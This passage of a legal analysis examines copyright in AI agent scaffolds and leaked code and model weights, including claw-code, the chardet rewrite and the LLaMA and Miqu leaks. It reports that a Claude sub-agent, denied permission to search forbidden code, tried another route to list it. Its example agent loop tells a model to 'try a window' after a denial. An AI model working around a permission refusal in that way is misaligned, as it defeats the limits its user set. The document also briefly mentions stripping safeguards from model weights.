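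At a second trial, a jury found that Google's copying was fair use. The Federal Circuit overturned that verdict as well in 2018. It saw "nothing fair" in Google copying Sun's declarations exactly and using them for the same purpose in a rival platform.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Google, six to two, in *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc.* (2021). Justice Breyer assumed "purely for argument's sake" that copyright covered the declarations, and held that Google's use of them was fair. The Court therefore did not choose between Stahl's view and the Federal Circuit's. The Congressional Research Service's *Google v. Oracle* (2021) calls the holding "relatively narrow" as a formal matter.

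Justice Thomas, dissenting, would have settled the question in Oracle's favour. The Copyright Act defines a computer program as instructions used "directly or indirectly" to bring about a result, and he argued that declarations do this indirectly by calling up other code. He also pointed out that Apple and Microsoft had written their own declarations for their phones. His reading of the definition is strong, but it doesn't explain why section 102(b) shouldn't apply when a program will run only with a particular name.

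### The four fair use factors

Breyer first considered the nature of the copied work. He found that declarations are further from the core of copyright than most code. They are closely tied to the library's organisation of tasks, which nobody claimed to own, and to the commands that programmers type. Much of their value also came from the effort programmers had put into learning them.

On the purpose of the copying, Justice Breyer accepted that Google's declarations did the same job as Sun's. But he considered the use transformative because Google had taken only what programmers needed to apply their skills in the different environment of smartphones. Google's profits did not change his conclusion.

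The share Google copied depends on what is counted in the total. Google took virtually all the declarations for the tasks it wanted, but those 11,500 lines were only 0.4 per cent of the 2.86 million lines in Sun's interface and its implementing code. Breyer used the larger total because the declarations exist to call up the implementing code. The Federal Circuit had thought Google needed only 170 lines to let programmers write in Java, but Breyer replied that Google could also legitimately want them to use what they knew of Sun's wider library.

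The effect on the market was the most disputed factor. Breyer relied on evidence that Sun's product was mainly for desktop and laptop computers, that Sun had struggled in the phone business, and that Android was not a substitute. He added that some of the money Oracle wanted came from programmers' investment in learning Java, and he had no reason to think copyright protects that investment. He also thought that giving Oracle control of the declarations would put a "lock" on future programs. Thomas thought the harm was obvious. He said Google's copying had destroyed 97.5 per cent of the value of Oracle's partnership with Amazon.

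A rival coding agent that reused Claude Code's hook names would have a good fair use argument on the nature of the work and the amount copied. Its argument on purpose and market would be weaker than Google's, because it would do the same job on the same computers for the same customers. In 2023, in a case about Andy Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince, the Supreme Court held that a use needs more justification when it shares the original's purpose. Jenkins therefore doubts that the Python rewrite claw-code is transformative enough.

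Claw-code's developer, though, set out to recreate much of the program, and a list of hook names is much less to copy. A customer who leaves Claude Code because her hooks also run in Codex leaves mainly because she can take her own work with her. Breyer's argument about programmers' investment fits that situation well, as does Boudin's, which was about two direct competitors. A fair use defence would therefore probably succeed for names that customers already use in their own files.

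### SAS and the formats customers depend on

World Programming's product could run programs that customers had written in SAS's language. European courts considered the product before American courts did. In 2012, the EU's Court of Justice held that neither a programming language nor the format of a program's data files is protected expression under the Software Directive. It left open whether a language or format could be copyrighted as a separate work if it was its author's own intellectual creation. The English courts later found that World Programming had infringed only by copying wording from SAS's manuals into its own.

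SAS also sued World Programming for copyright infringement in Texas over the form of the commands its users write and the design of the program's output. An earlier version of SAS's software was in the public domain, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *SAS Institute, Inc. v. World Programming Ltd* (2023). The trial judge held a special hearing to decide what copyright still covered. World Programming showed that a substantial part of the disputed material was unprotectable, so SAS had to prove that some of the rest was protectable (Jones, Johnson and Esquenet, 2023).

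According to the law firm Finnegan, SAS relied on its copyright registration and the creativity of its system instead of showing which elements copyright covered. The Federal Circuit ruled against SAS in April 2023. Judge Newman dissented, and IPWatchdog's *Newman Dissents from CAFC View that SAS Failed to Show Copyrightability* (2023) quotes her as calling the ruling a "far-reaching change".

The decision leaves open whether copyright can cover an interface. But under this approach, once a competitor had shown that many of the names and formats in Claude Code's interface were functional or in common use, Anthropic would have to identify the ones it still claimed, not just argue that the interface was creative. It might also have to show that a person, not Claude, had chosen them.

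### From plugin formats to system prompts

Some parts of a scaffold resemble Java's declarations more than others. A part resembles them closely if someone else's work would stop running after a competitor changed that part's wording.

Plugin formats are the clearest interfaces. A plugin is an installable bundle of additions, such as commands and hooks. Claude Code's plugins keep a description file in a folder called `.claude-plugin`. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenHands, an open-source scaffold, accepts this folder as well as one called `.plugin`, and that Codex also supports the format. Independent developers write plugins, and a rival must recognise the exact folder and field names to run them. Anthropic would have a very weak claim against a rival for using those names. A court following *Lotus* could call the format a method of operation, the EU ruling on data files supports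 the same conclusion, and elsewhere a rival would have a good fair use defence.

Anthropic has even less basis for objecting to a rival's use of its settings formats, at least when the rival only reads them. Barbaste and colleagues report that Codex can import Claude Code's saved sessions and offers to translate a user's settings into its own format. The files contain the user's choices and conversations, much as a Lotus macro contained a user's own sequence of commands. Borland's similar Key Reader feature let Quattro run some Lotus macros without displaying Lotus's menus. The trial judge ruled against the Key Reader too, but Stahl's decision overturned that ruling.

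Hook names are nearly as functional. Hooks, which let users attach their own commands to a scaffold, were a distinctive feature of Claude Code in April 2026, but by July nine of the eleven scaffolds had them. Codex took Anthropic's names, while Mistral Vibe uses `before_tool` and `after_tool` where Claude Code has `PreToolUse` and `PostToolUse`. Mistral's choice shows that other names were available, which would help Anthropic under the Federal Circuit's 2014 reasoning but not under *Lotus*.

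Anthropic would also have trouble because the hook names are so short. The Copyright Office does not register individual words or short phrases. Lotus told the Supreme Court that it claimed no monopoly on any single command, such as "COPY", only on the menu tree as a whole. Anthropic would have to claim the whole list of hooks, which is much shorter than Lotus's list of 469 commands.

Tool schemas are harder to classify. A schema gives a tool's name and the inputs it accepts, usually with an English description that helps the model decide when to use it. OpenHands has a tool for starting sub-agents whose inputs are `prompt`, `subagent_type`, `description` and `resume`. Barbaste and colleagues call this design "conspicuously" like Claude Code's. Such a tool is normally called by the model, not by a programmer. If a model works better with tool names that were in its training data, the investment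 came from the company that trained it rather than from programmers, so the arguments of Boudin and Breyer are somewhat weaker here.

People do rely on some tool names, however. A permission rule such as `Bash(npm *)` works only in a scaffold that has a tool called `Bash`. Most names and inputs are also so ordinary that copyright could hardly protect them individually. Anthropic's claim would be stronger against someone who copied the descriptions of all 43 tools word for word. A model needs some description of each tool, but a competitor can write its own, just as Borland could write its own code.

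System prompts are the least like an interface, because no customer's file depends on how Anthropic worded an instruction such as "read a file before editing it". If engineers wrote the text themselves, Anthropic would have a fairly strong claim against someone who copied a long prompt verbatim, though the question appears untested in court. The claim would be much weaker against a competitor who reworded the instructions.

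Developers imitate each other's prompts. Barbaste and colleagues report that a comment in the source code of Hermes, a scaffold by Nous Research, describes part of its prompt as "modeled on" one in OpenClaw. OpenClaw is open source, so its licence may permit this. A similar comment about Claude Code would give Anthropic evidence of copying, which copyright owners often struggle to find.

### What was already public

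Barbaste and colleagues compared versions of the scaffolds from April and July 2026, and much of the copying they describe appeared in that period, just after the leak. But OpenAI and OpenHands could have made all these changes without opening a leaked file, and the study gives no evidence that they did. Anthropic documents its hooks, and outsiders need to know the plugin format to write plugins. Settings files are on users' own computers. Anthropic also offers the Claude Agent SDK, a package that lets programmers build on Claude Code's tools, hooks and sub-agents.

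Tool descriptions and system prompts were less public, but a determined user could read them without the source map. The build tool that compacts a program's code shortens variable names but has to preserve the text that the program sends to the model, so she could find that text in the ordinary package. She could also record it as it left her computer. According to Jenkins, the leak made clear for the first time how Claude Code assembles the context it gives the model, but a competitor may copy that method in its own code.

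A company that publishes documentation keeps the copyright in its wording, which is why World Programming lost the claim over its manuals. But Anthropic could win a lawsuit over names and formats and still not keep any capability from its competitors. After the trial judge ruled against Borland in 1992, the company removed the Lotus menus from Quattro and still had a working spreadsheet. Similarly, a scaffold maker that lost a case over hook names could rename its hooks. Its customers would have to edit their files, but the agent would work as well as before.

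## Rewriting leaked code with AI

A competitor that reuses Claude Code's hook names takes very little of the program. On the day of the leak, a Korean developer named Sigrid Jin set out to recreate much more of it, using another company's AI to write the code.

### From leaked archive to claw-code

Jin, writing as instructkr (2026) in *Rewriting Project Claw Code*, says he woke at 4 a.m. to find programmers in a frenzy over the leak. His girlfriend worried that Anthropic might take legal action against him just for having the code on his computer, so he ported its main features to Python and published the result, he says, before sunrise. He used oh-my-codex, a tool that directs OpenAI's Codex through long tasks, for the whole job, from reading the original code to testing the new version. A mirror of the repository, *Rewriting Project Claw Code* (2026), dates the Python files 8:16 a.m. Pacific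 time, about seven hours after Chaofan Shou announced the leak. The repository had earlier held the leaked source, which Jin removed after considering the legal and ethical questions.

Some accounts exaggerate what Jin achieved that morning. Freire writes that Jin translated the entire codebase, and Gregg and Koustenis describe 512,000 lines "rewritten and published to the world". Jin's page lists eight Python files, most of which only catalogued the original's commands and tools or summarised the port's progress. He admitted that the port was not yet a full replacement for Claude Code.

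A version in Rust, another programming language, followed the same day. By mid-2026, Rust made up 96 per cent of the repository and the Python remained only for reference, according to UltraWorkers' *Claw Code*. ghtrends' *Treat the README warning as the product boundary* (2026) reported that the project had more than 193,000 stars (users' bookmarks) and 109,000 forks by June. But its developers no longer presented it as a serious product, and a later front page, *Claw Code*, describes the repository as "closer to a museum exhibit" and directs readers to two other scaffolds.

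Jin first wrote that his rewrite captured the architectural patterns of "Claude Code's agent harness". A later version of *Claw Code* changes "Claude Code's" to "Claw Code's" in that sentence. The edit would not help him much in court, because Anthropic could still quote the original.

Anthropic had not sued over claw-code by 8 April, according to Gregg and Koustenis, and no lawsuit appears to have followed.

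### Why it was not a clean room

Jin's method lacked the separation that defines a clean room. Codex read the leaked source and wrote the Python in a single session, directed by Jin, who had also studied the source. The project included a "parity audit", a command that compared the port with a local copy of the leaked archive.

A rewrite can be legal even if its author saw the original, but it is harder to defend. The copyright owner must prove copying, which a court can infer if the defendant had access to the original and the two works are similar enough. James Bottomley (2026), in *Re: LLM based rewrites*, a message to fellow Linux developers, overstates this rule when he argues that anyone who has seen the original must prove that a similar work contains none of it. Anthropic would hardly need to rely on inference against Jin, who described his method in public. Anthropic and Jin would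 instead argue about whether he took protected expression or only functions that anyone may copy.

### The test from *Computer Associates v. Altai*

American courts often approach that question with a test from a 1992 dispute about programs that schedule jobs on IBM mainframes. Computer Associates had a component called ADAPTER, which let its scheduler run on different operating systems. Claude Arney, one of the company's programmers, left for a competitor, Altai, and secretly took ADAPTER's source code with him. He used it to write a similar component called OSCAR, copying about 30 per cent of the code from ADAPTER.

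Altai learned of this when Computer Associates sued in 1988. Altai then locked Arney's copy away, kept him out of the rewrite and gave eight other programmers a description of the operating system services that OSCAR needed. They finished a new version in about six months. Altai paid $364,444 for the copying in the old version, but Computer Associates argued that the new one still infringed because its structure resembled ADAPTER's.

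Walker (1992), in *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc*, ruled for Altai on the new version, even though the court assumed that Altai had access to ADAPTER's code while writing it. An earlier court had treated a program's overall purpose as its only idea and protected everything not necessary to that purpose. Judge Walker objected that a program consists of many smaller parts, each with an idea of its own. He set out a test with three steps:

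1. Abstraction: the court divides the original program into levels, from individual instructions up to its general purpose.
2. Filtration: at each level, the court removes ideas, whatever efficiency or outside requirements dictated, and anything in the public domain.
3. Comparison: the court asks whether the defendant copied any of the expression that remains, and how important that part is to the original program.

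Very little of ADAPTER remained protected after filtration. The list of operating system services depended on the systems themselves, and the general layout was obvious to anyone who knew what such a program did. A few lists of the information exchanged between parts of the program resembled protected ones but contributed too little to matter. Walker admitted that the exact limits of protection for a program's structure were "not completely clear".

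The Ninth Circuit, whose law would apply to a case in San Francisco, words its test differently but also excludes unprotected elements before deciding whether there is infringement.

### Testing a translated agent loop

Suppose an engineer wrote this agent loop in TypeScript:

```typescript
async function runAgent(task: string) {
  const history = [systemPrompt, task];
  let strikes = 0;
  while (strikes < 3) {
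    const reply = await model.send(history, tools);
    history.push(reply);
    if (!reply.toolCall) return reply.text;
    if (isDenied(reply.toolCall)) {
      strikes++;
      history.push("That door is locked. Try a window, but don't break it.");
    } else {
      history.push(await runTool(reply.toolCall));
    }
  }
  return summarise(history);
}
```

After the file leaks, someone gives it to an AI and asks for the same thing in Python:

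```python
async def run_agent(task):
    history = [SYSTEM_PROMPT, task]
    strikes = 0
    while strikes < 3:
        reply = await model.send(history, TOOLS)
        history.append(reply)
        if not reply.tool_call:
            return reply.text
        if is_denied(reply.tool_call):
            strikes += 1
            history.append("That door is locked. Try a window, but don't break it.")
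        else:
            history.append(await run_tool(reply.tool_call))
    return summarise(history)
```

Both versions send the conversation to a model and run whatever tool it requests. They stop when the model answers in plain text or has made three forbidden requests.

In the abstraction step, a court could start with the individual lines of code and then consider what information the parts exchange. The next level up is the parts, such as the permission check and the tool runner, and the order in which the loop uses them. The highest level is the purpose, which is to let a model use tools until it finishes a task.

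Filtration first removes the code's purpose, because it is an idea. It also removes the basic cycle of calling the model, running a tool and adding the result to the conversation, since an efficient agent loop can hardly work any other way. The three-strikes rule is a method, so anyone may use it, even though the engineer could have chosen a different limit.

Outside requirements also dictate some of the code. The company that runs the model decides what form a request must take, and both languages use `await` for an operation that takes time. The programmer Philip Greenspun gives a similar example, a call that a standard library makes unavoidable. The court would also ignore any part of the loop that the engineer took from a public-domain example and any lines that only an AI had written.

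The message about the locked door would probably survive filtration because the task didn't require those words. The Python version repeats them exactly, since they are English text for the model and needed no translation. In the comparison step, a court might still consider one short message too minor to matter, but dozens of copied messages would be more serious.

The result could be different for a whole scaffold. Suppose the original divides its permission rules among 25 files in a way that neither efficiency nor convention required, and the port has the same 25 files with the same helper functions in the same order. Together, those choices might be protected structure. This is a risk for claw-code, because Jin wrote that his port mirrored the leaked program's main file layout, the names of its subsystems, and its lists of commands and tools. If Claude wrote most of the lines, Anthropic's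 best claim may rest on this arrangement, though much of it is functional too.

Lawyers will find it hard to predict how a court would do this. Digital Law Online, a legal text by one of five computer scientists who advised a court on the *Altai* test, notes that the test's language is unfamiliar to the technical experts who have to apply it.

### Does a translation escape copyright?

The Copyright Act lists translations among its examples of derivative works, which only the copyright owner may make or authorise. Anthropic's best argument is that using AI to turn TypeScript into Python is translation. Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, points out that a program translated into Lisp would look very different from the original, yet most people would agree that it was derived from it. In an older decision that Walker quotes, the court warned that if new wording were enough to avoid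 infringement, a plagiarist could escape "by immaterial variations".

Anthropic could also object to the copy that Jin gave to Codex, whatever the AI wrote afterwards. Under *Sega*, copies made during development can infringe unless fair use excuses them. Freire thinks fair use would be a weak defence for a competing program that closely reimplements unpublished code.

Jin's best argument is that translating a program differs from translating a novel. A French translation of a novel keeps the plot, characters and scenes, which copyright protects if they are detailed enough, while a Python translation of a program keeps mainly what the program does, which copyright doesn't protect. In *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2024), the Ninth Circuit also held that software is a derivative work only if it incorporates the original's protected material, so merely working with the original isn't enough.

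*Altai* helps Jin less than it seems to, because the eight programmers in that case worked from a description of what the operating systems provided, whereas Codex worked from the source. Anthropic should have the better case if the port follows human-written files statement by statement, and Jin should if Codex used the source to learn how the scaffold worked and then organised the new program differently. Jin's early files probably contained too little working code to support a strong claim over anything except the layout and lists. The later Rust version would need its own comparison, since a rewrite of a rewrite can still contain some of the original's expression.

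### Starting from a description

Dan Blanchard tried to avoid translation when he rebuilt chardet, a Python library that detects a text's character encoding. Mark Pilgrim had released it in 2006 under the LGPL, a licence that requires modified versions to keep the same licence. Blanchard had maintained the library since 2012 and wanted more permissive terms. He wrote a design document, gave Claude an empty repository, and told it not to use the old code. Blanchard says in *chardet rewrite controversy* that the job took five days and would have taken him months working alone.

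According to Meeker's *The Chardet Controversy*, Blanchard released the new version on 2 March 2026. Pilgrim objected two days later that Blanchard's close knowledge of the old code meant he had no right to change the licence. Blanchard replied with results from JPlag, a program that detects plagiarism even when someone has changed the names and formatting. It found a maximum similarity of 1.30 per cent between the new version and the previous one. The three matching passages were import statements, standard code for reading commands, and a false match between two unrelated lists.

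A low similarity score can't settle whether a rewrite copied the original, because a close translation into another language could score low too. Averages are even less reliable. Blanchard's previous release kept the old detection code unchanged, but its average similarity to the release before it was only 3.3 per cent because he had added a great deal of new material.

The design is better evidence that the new chardet is a separate work. Old versions ran many detectors side by side and compared their scores, while the new one passes text through twelve stages in sequence. *Can coding agents relicense open source through a "clean room" implementation* (Willison, 2026) quotes Richard Fontana, who helped write the current version of the LGPL, as seeing no basis for applying that license to the new chardet. Fontana wrote that nobody had identified any protected expression that survived in it.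 Claw-code is harder to defend on this point because Jin advertised how closely its layout followed the original.

Malus takes the separation further by giving the two jobs in a clean room to different AI agents. Dylan Ayrey and Mike Nolan presented the idea in 2026 at FOSDEM, an open-source conference. The summary of their talk, *Let's end open source together with this one simple trick*, says that MongoDB, a database company, used an AI agent in 2025 to recreate and relicense thousands of lines from another project. The Malus website is satire, but 404 Media's *This AI Tool Rips Off Open Source Software Without Violating Copyright* reports that a real company runs it and charges for working clones.

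*Could AI reverse engineer open source into the public domain* (Techstrong) describes a process in which one set of agents is supposed to write a specification from public documentation, without looking at the source code, and a second set writes the program from that specification. *Can AI Legally Clone Open Source?* (Russ, 2026) instead describes the first model as examining the project itself, which would make the specification more likely to carry over protected expression.

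A service that used only Anthropic's public documentation would face little risk from a claim about the leak, but it would miss the unreleased features. If its first model read the leaked source, the second could reproduce those features in new code, though the service might still face a trade secret claim, at least while the information remained secret.

### Can a trained model be the clean team?

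Even if the second model never receives the source code, its training data may have included it. When Blanchard asked Claude to describe the old chardet from memory, it explained much of the design in detail but left out several detectors and invented names for parts that had none. Claude could describe too much of the design to count as a clean team in the traditional sense, though it could not reliably reproduce the source.

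An AI rewrite should not infringe copyright just because the model was trained on the original code. Walker assumed access in *Altai* and still found no infringement, so a court could likewise assume that a model had seen the original and examine what it wrote. Russ treats the question as open in the UK, where no court has fully decided whether a model's training can make its output a copy. The risk of infringement is greatest when a model repeats distinctive passages it has memorised.

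A clean rewrite is in one respect easier for Claude Code than for chardet, because a model whose training ended before 31 March 2026 can't have learned the source of version 2.1.88 from the leak. Its training data may still include the 2025 leak or the compact code that Anthropic distributed. Models trained later may have learned from copies of the leaked source, discussions of the leak, or claw-code. A company that wanted a clean team could choose an older model, but it would still need evidence of what was in the training data, which AI developers rarely disclose in enough detail. Bottomley doubts that users of a model could provide the necessary proof without recreating the expensive separation of a real clean room.

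Telling an AI agent to stay away from the original is also not enough. On the first day of the chardet project, one of Claude's sub-agents tried to search Blanchard's copy of the old code, and he refused permission. It then tried to list the folder another way. Two days later, after the new detection engine was complete, sub-agents read an old 567-line file in full while checking how some settings worked. Blanchard knows this because the software recorded every session. Similar records could help a careful company prove separation, but they would also show a court every time the separation failed.

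### From months to hours

AI makes copyright less effective at slowing competitors, even if judges apply *Altai* exactly as before, because much of the delay came from the expense of writing new code. The Phoenix BIOS took about four months of engineering, according to Techstrong's article, and Altai took six months to rewrite one component. Reed Smith argues that AI has reduced the cost of such work by orders of magnitude.

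Lawsuits have not sped up as much. Computer Associates discovered Altai's copying in July 1988, and the appeals court first ruled in June 1992. Altai had been shipping its rewritten version since November 1989. A defendant with an AI agent might now replace disputed code within days of receiving a complaint. The copyright owner could still win money for the earlier infringement, but an order to stop using the old code would delay the defendant much less.

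The first version of a rewrite takes hours, but a dependable replacement can take much longer. Blanchard's compatibility code had bugs that took weeks to fix, and claw-code's developers were still tracking differences from the original months after the leak. A company that needs a dependable product gains less from an overnight rewrite than someone who only wants to experiment.

AI companies could make rewriting leaked code somewhat harder again by refusing to help with it. Since late October 2026, developers have complained that Claude Code won't work on recreations of existing games, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games*. One of them makes digital versions of board games for clients who own the games. Anthropic has not announced a change, and the refusals seem inconsistent. A similar restriction on leaked code would affect only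 people who depended on the company that imposed it. Jin used OpenAI's Codex, and Jenkins reports that xAI gave him credit to use its Grok models, which he said "greatly helped" with the rewrite.

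## Leaked model weights

An AI agent can rewrite a leaked scaffold in Python within hours, but it can't do the same with a leaked model's weights, which are billions of numbers. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) gives the example of an entry specifying that matrix 5 in layer 3 should contain 0.1, 1.2 and so on. Nobody can read such a file, work out what each number does and write different numbers that do the same job.

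A model's weights are numbers that start as random values. During training, computers adjust them repeatedly so that the model predicts its training data better. Engineers choose the data, the design and the training method. If someone leaked a full description of how Anthropic trained Claude, a competitor would still need the data and a great many chips, and its training run would produce a different model.

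Leaked weights spread as direct copies, but recipients can alter them cheaply. They can fine-tune a model (train it a little further on their own examples) or average its weights with those of a related model. They can also remove its safeguards; Henderson and Lemley cite research in which deleting just 3 per cent of a model's weights was enough.

### The cost of running a copy

To run, a model has to fit in a computer's memory. At two bytes per weight, a model with 65 billion weights takes up 130 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary graphics card can hold. Quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely, can cut that to about 33 gigabytes with some loss of quality. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights and takes up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than the 640 gigabytes available on a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips.

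Few hobbyists own such a server, but anyone with enough money can rent one by the hour. Storage is cheap, so a person who can't run a leaked model today can keep the file until suitable hardware costs less.

Hardware costs and lawsuits deter different people. A hobbyist who doesn't fear a lawsuit may be unable to run a large model. A company that does fear one can easily afford the servers, and so can a foreign intelligence service.

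### Do weights have a copyright owner?

Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably does not protect model weights in most cases, mainly because US law requires a human author. They compare training a model to prompting one, and the Copyright Office does not consider prompting enough for authorship. Developers influence the result by changing the data or the method, but an automatic process determines the value of each weight.

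They also argue that weights are functional. Weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and section 102(b) excludes procedures from copyright.

The best counter-argument is an analogy to object code, the ones and zeros that a processor executes. Courts protect it even though people can't easily read it and every part of it has a function. Also, someone who takes leaked weights copies the whole file, whereas defendants in cases about functional elements, such as Borland, usually copied only part of a program. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is compiled from source code that a programmer wrote, so it retains the programmer's expression, whereas weights have no human-written original.

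That reply answers the comparison with object code, but a developer could still base a claim on its own choices. It may carefully select and filter its training data and write thousands of example conversations to shape how a model behaves. Lee's argument that people can become authors by directing an AI's work could apply here too. Henderson and Lemley accept that a creative selection of data might qualify for a thin copyright in the dataset, but they doubt that this would extend to the model, because a trained model is rarely similar enough to its dataset to count as a derivative work.

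The software that runs a model is easier to protect legally than the weights, since programmers often write it themselves. But protecting that software would hardly help the owner of leaked weights, because other programs can usually run the same files.

The EU also gives the maker of a database a right, separate from copyright, that rewards investment instead of creativity. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi, 2024) suggests that this right could cover weights as a collection of numbers that a user can retrieve one by one. The argument has serious problems. The EU's Court of Justice has held that the right rewards investment in collecting existing data, not in creating new data, and training creates the weights. A single weight also means nothing by itself. Even if the argument succeeded, the right would protect only European makers, so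 it might help the French company Mistral but not Anthropic.

### Other people's works inside a model

Two European courts have considered whether a model contains illegal copies of the works its developer used to train it. A finding that it does would not make the developer the owner of the weights.

Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It still argued that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" of its photographs by making the weights available for download in Britain. The High Court rejected that argument in November 2025. According to Mondaq, the court accepted that an intangible file could be an infringing copy, but only if it contained or reproduced the work. Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, reports that on the evidence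 the weights had never stored copies of Getty's photographs.

A week later, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German organisation that collects royalties for musicians. It held that OpenAI's models contained memorised copies of song lyrics. OpenAI could still appeal. In July 2026, the same court also ruled for GEMA against Suno, a music generator, in a case about six German songs (The Munich Eye, *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA*). The judges compared a model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores a work imperfectly, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026).

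The Suno ruling conflicts less with the decision in *Getty* than The Freelance suggests when it calls the two directly contradictory. The English judge found no stored copies, while in Munich the models could reproduce the songs, and these findings can both be right. By Franceschelli and colleagues' figures, Llama 3's training text would fill about 32 terabytes, but the weights of its 70-billion-parameter version fill only 140 gigabytes. The model can't store all of that text, but it does store some things that appeared often in it. When Franceschelli and colleagues tested Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", the model gave "green" a probability of 0.2 after "Colorless", compared with 0.003 for "red" or "blue", and gave each of the remaining words a probability above 0.9.

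Tobitt (2025) reported in December that a judge had given Getty permission to appeal because the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" and for software generally. The case went to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, and no judgment appears to have followed.

If Getty wins, the ruling could affect leaked weights more than hosted models. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that only the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion enters the UK. The web version runs on servers abroad and would presumably not infringe. A photographer or songwriter might then be able to make a British or German host remove a leaked model, even if its developer had no copyright to rely on. But they would have little reason to seek the removal of a dangerous model that had not memorised their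 work.

The Munich approach could also help AI companies. A company could write its own text, make sure its model memorised it, and then claim that anyone who copied the weights had copied the text. Henderson and Lemley consider this technically dubious and doubt that any company would try it, because AI companies tell courts that their models do not store copies of training data.

### What a model licence can do

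Many companies that publish weights attach a licence with conditions. The Llama 2 licence, for example, bans certain harmful uses and the use of the model to improve competing language models. A copyright licence gives people permission to do something that would otherwise infringe copyright. If nobody owns copyright in the weights, people don't need that permission, and the company must rely on contract law instead.

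A contract binds only those who agree to it. People who download Llama from Meta's official page have to click to accept its terms, which is probably enough to bind them. But users regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing, as Henderson and Lemley note. Someone who downloads a leaked model from a torrent has usually not agreed to any terms, so the owner may have a contract claim only against the person who leaked it.

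Even a valid contract may not be enforceable in every American court. Contract claims arise under state law, and section 301 of the Copyright Act overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that rights under a simple two-party contract are not equivalent to copyright, because they bind only the parties. Many courts follow that decision. Courts in the Second and Sixth Circuits, and perhaps the Ninth, have recently been more willing to reject a contract claim that mainly tries to forbid copying. An AI company in San Francisco, which is in the Ninth Circuit, would therefore be taking a risk if it depended on such a claim.

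Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its rules on responsible use, although people have openly used image models to make sexual images of others without consent. They conclude that legislators should ban harmful uses by statute rather than rely on companies' licences. Some of the largest companies in the world wrote these licences and could afford to enforce them, so the lack of lawsuits suggests that their lawyers also have doubts about the licences. It could also mean that suing individual users is not worth the money.

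### NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu

The first notable leak of commercial weights came from NovelAI, which sold subscriptions to a service for generating stories and anime-style pictures. On 6 October 2022, three days after the company launched its image generator, someone broke into its GitHub repositories. The image model's weights and much of the company's source code soon circulated by torrent. NovelAI had built the model by training Stable Diffusion further, so free tools for Stable Diffusion could run it with few changes.

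Hobbyists averaged NovelAI's leaked weights with those of other models and shared the results. Anything V3, one of the most popular anime models of the following months, is widely believed to descend from the leak. This is difficult to prove because merging changes all the original numbers. NovelAI disclosed the break-in and kept improving its service, and it does not appear to have sued anyone for using the weights.

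The weights of Meta's first LLaMA models leaked less than two weeks after Meta announced the models. Meta had offered the weights only to approved researchers and similar applicants. In early March 2023, a user called llamanon posted a torrent of them on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023) reports that someone then proposed adding the link to Meta's GitHub page, supposedly to "save bandwidth".

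The leaked models spread quickly because the smaller ones needed little hardware. Within about a week, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software that ran the smallest version, with 7 billion weights, on a laptop. Researchers at Stanford fine-tuned that version on 52,000 examples they had generated with an OpenAI model. They called the result Alpaca and estimated its total cost at under $600. Some later projects tried to respect Meta's licence by publishing only the differences between their weights and LLaMA's. These differences were useless without the original weights, but the precaution achieved almost nothing because the leak let anyone download those too.

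Meta sent GitHub a takedown notice around 20 March. One target, llama-dl, contained a script for downloading the weights, not the weights themselves. Its developer publicly disputed Meta's copyright. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta gave up as copies multiplied and people began to contest its requests. No court therefore decided whether the notices were justified. In July 2023, Meta published Llama 2 for anyone to download and allowed most companies to use it commercially.

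Mistral did not try to have its leaked model removed. In late January 2024, an anonymous user posted a quantised model called Miqu on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Users noticed that it performed unusually well and that its answers resembled those of Mistral's models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on 31 January that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model. Mistral had trained it from Llama 2. On the Hugging Face page, Mensch suggested that the uploader consider crediting Mistral.

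Users converted Miqu back to a more precise format, which made it easier to fine-tune, and then built new models from it, such as Midnight Miqu. Mistral probably had a good contract claim against its customer. But a lawsuit would have publicised a model Mistral no longer needed, and the company might have had to explain what rights it had in weights derived from Meta's.

These cases show that owners could not recover leaked weights, but they are weak evidence of what a more determined owner could achieve. Meta soon chose to give its models away, and Mistral was already working on better models. None of the three leaked models was dangerous enough for a government to try to stop its spread. They were also small by today's standards, so hardware requirements limited their use much less than they would for a leading model in 2026.

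No later leak of weights from a leading closed model, such as Claude or GPT, appears to have become public. A copy of the largest Llama 3.1 model appeared online in July 2024, but only a day before Meta released the weights itself. A company might keep a theft of its weights quiet, so the absence of reports does not prove that none have been stolen.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities. It is the closest equivalent to rewriting leaked code, but it doesn't require a leak. Someone sends a model many thousands of questions, saves the answers and uses them as training data. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but they object when a competitor distils their models.

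On 23 February 2026, five weeks before the Claude Code leak, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading other models' answers |
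| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | agents, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by agents, tool use |

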